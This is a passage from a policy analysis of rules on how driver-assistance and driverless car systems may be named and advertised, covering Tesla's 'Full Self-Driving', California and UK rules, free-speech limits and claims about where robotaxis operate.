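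The same survey is also evidence against blaming the name. The figure was higher, 53%, for General Motors' Super Cruise, whose name doesn't describe any particular ability, and only 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which has "pilot" in its name. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that experience probably affects what they think the car can do more than any name does.

More recent evidence supports this. The Assembly committee's June 2026 analysis summarizes a study in *Frontiers in Psychology* of people who use Tesla's systems. Drivers on highways grew complacent, and some texted or slept. In cities, where the "Full Self-Driving" test software made erratic mistakes, drivers became tense and watchful. Both systems had names that suggested they were highly capable, but drivers adjusted to how the car behaved.

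The committee also describes a 2012 trial in which Google let employees use its prototype cars on the freeway part of their commute. Google told them to watch the road at all times and filmed them. Some turned away from the driver's seat to look for a phone charger. They knew what the car was, so a better name would not have helped. Names probably matter most when people choose a car and on their first few drives, and a rule on names cannot replace a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road.

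### Free speech and vagueness

American courts allow a state to ban commercial speech that is actually misleading. Since 1982, the Supreme Court has held that a state can't completely ban speech that is only potentially misleading if the company could present the same information without deceiving people. Under Cox's findings, "Full Self-Driving" without a qualifier is actually misleading and so unprotected. "Autopilot", the name Tesla gave up, has a stronger claim to protection.

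Tesla's strongest argument is therefore the one about its disclaimers. The AAA Foundation experiment gives it some support, since clear training about the system's limits may partly explain why the DriveAssist group understood the car better. But a buyer may read the disclaimer once and see the name every day. The DMV could also reply that it banned "Autopilot" only for a Level 2 system. A court could reasonably decide either way.

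Standards like what a "reasonably prudent person" would infer from a name are common throughout consumer law, and companies can test names in advance, which answers the objection that the standard is too vague to follow. A carmaker that spends millions of dollars on a launch can afford to show a name to a few hundred people first. If 40% of them think that they could take a nap while the car drives, the company knows that the name is misleading.

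Britain's list avoids most of the uncertainty, since a marketing department can search its copy for eight terms in a few seconds. But a company can get around the list by inventing a new term, so Britain also needs the vaguer offense. California's approach covers new terms, but its case over two existing ones took more than four years from the start of the investigation to the decision.

### Claims about where a driverless car works

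The table applies each rule to two claims. In the first, a company calls its Level 2 system self-driving. In the second, a company that runs a driverless service in one part of a city advertises that its cars "work anywhere".

| Rule | Level 2 system called self-driving | Driverless service said to "work anywhere" |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV regulation | Covered, in advertising to sell or lease a vehicle | Not covered: the car is autonomous, and a ride is not a sale or lease |
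| California naming statute | Covered | Not covered: it applies only to Level 2 |
| UK protected terms | Covered from January 7, 2027 | Not covered if the vehicle is authorized |
| UK confusion offense | Covered | Not covered if the vehicle is authorized |
| China's 2025 instructions | Covered | Not covered: they concern driver assistance |
| General consumer law, such as the US ban on deceptive trade practices | Covered | Covered if it misleads customers about something that affects their choice |
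| US securities law | Covered if it misleads investors | Covered if it misleads investors, with protection for forecasts |

California's rules on names and advertising may not cover Tesla's Bay Area service, where a driver supervises a Level 2 system. Electrek objects to Tesla describing these rides as robotaxis. The DMV's regulation doesn't apply, because passengers neither buy nor lease the car. The naming statute might, since its ban on misleading descriptions of Level 2 features isn't limited to sales, though its drafters probably weren't thinking of taxis. Tesla could answer that "Robotaxi" names a service, not a feature, and that it tells customers about the Level 2 system when they sign up.

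General consumer law is the main protection when a service really is driverless, and "works anywhere" would be hard to prosecute under it. The company could argue that the phrase described its software, or that it was ordinary boasting, which the law tolerates when no sensible customer would rely on it. A rider whose pickup the app refuses loses only a minute or two, so few regulators would spend years on a case.

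Some claims about an ODD deserve more attention because riders can't check them by placing a pin. If a company advertises that its cars are safe in any rain, or that nobody needs to watch them, a rider may get in because of that claim. The DMV can act against a company that misrepresents safety information to the department, as it did with Cruise, but its advertising regulation doesn't cover what a robotaxi company tells its passengers. The regulation would cover these claims if it applied to rides as well as the sale or lease of vehicles, and to the stated ODD as well as the word "autonomous". The department already has each company's approved ODD, so it could compare advertisements against it.
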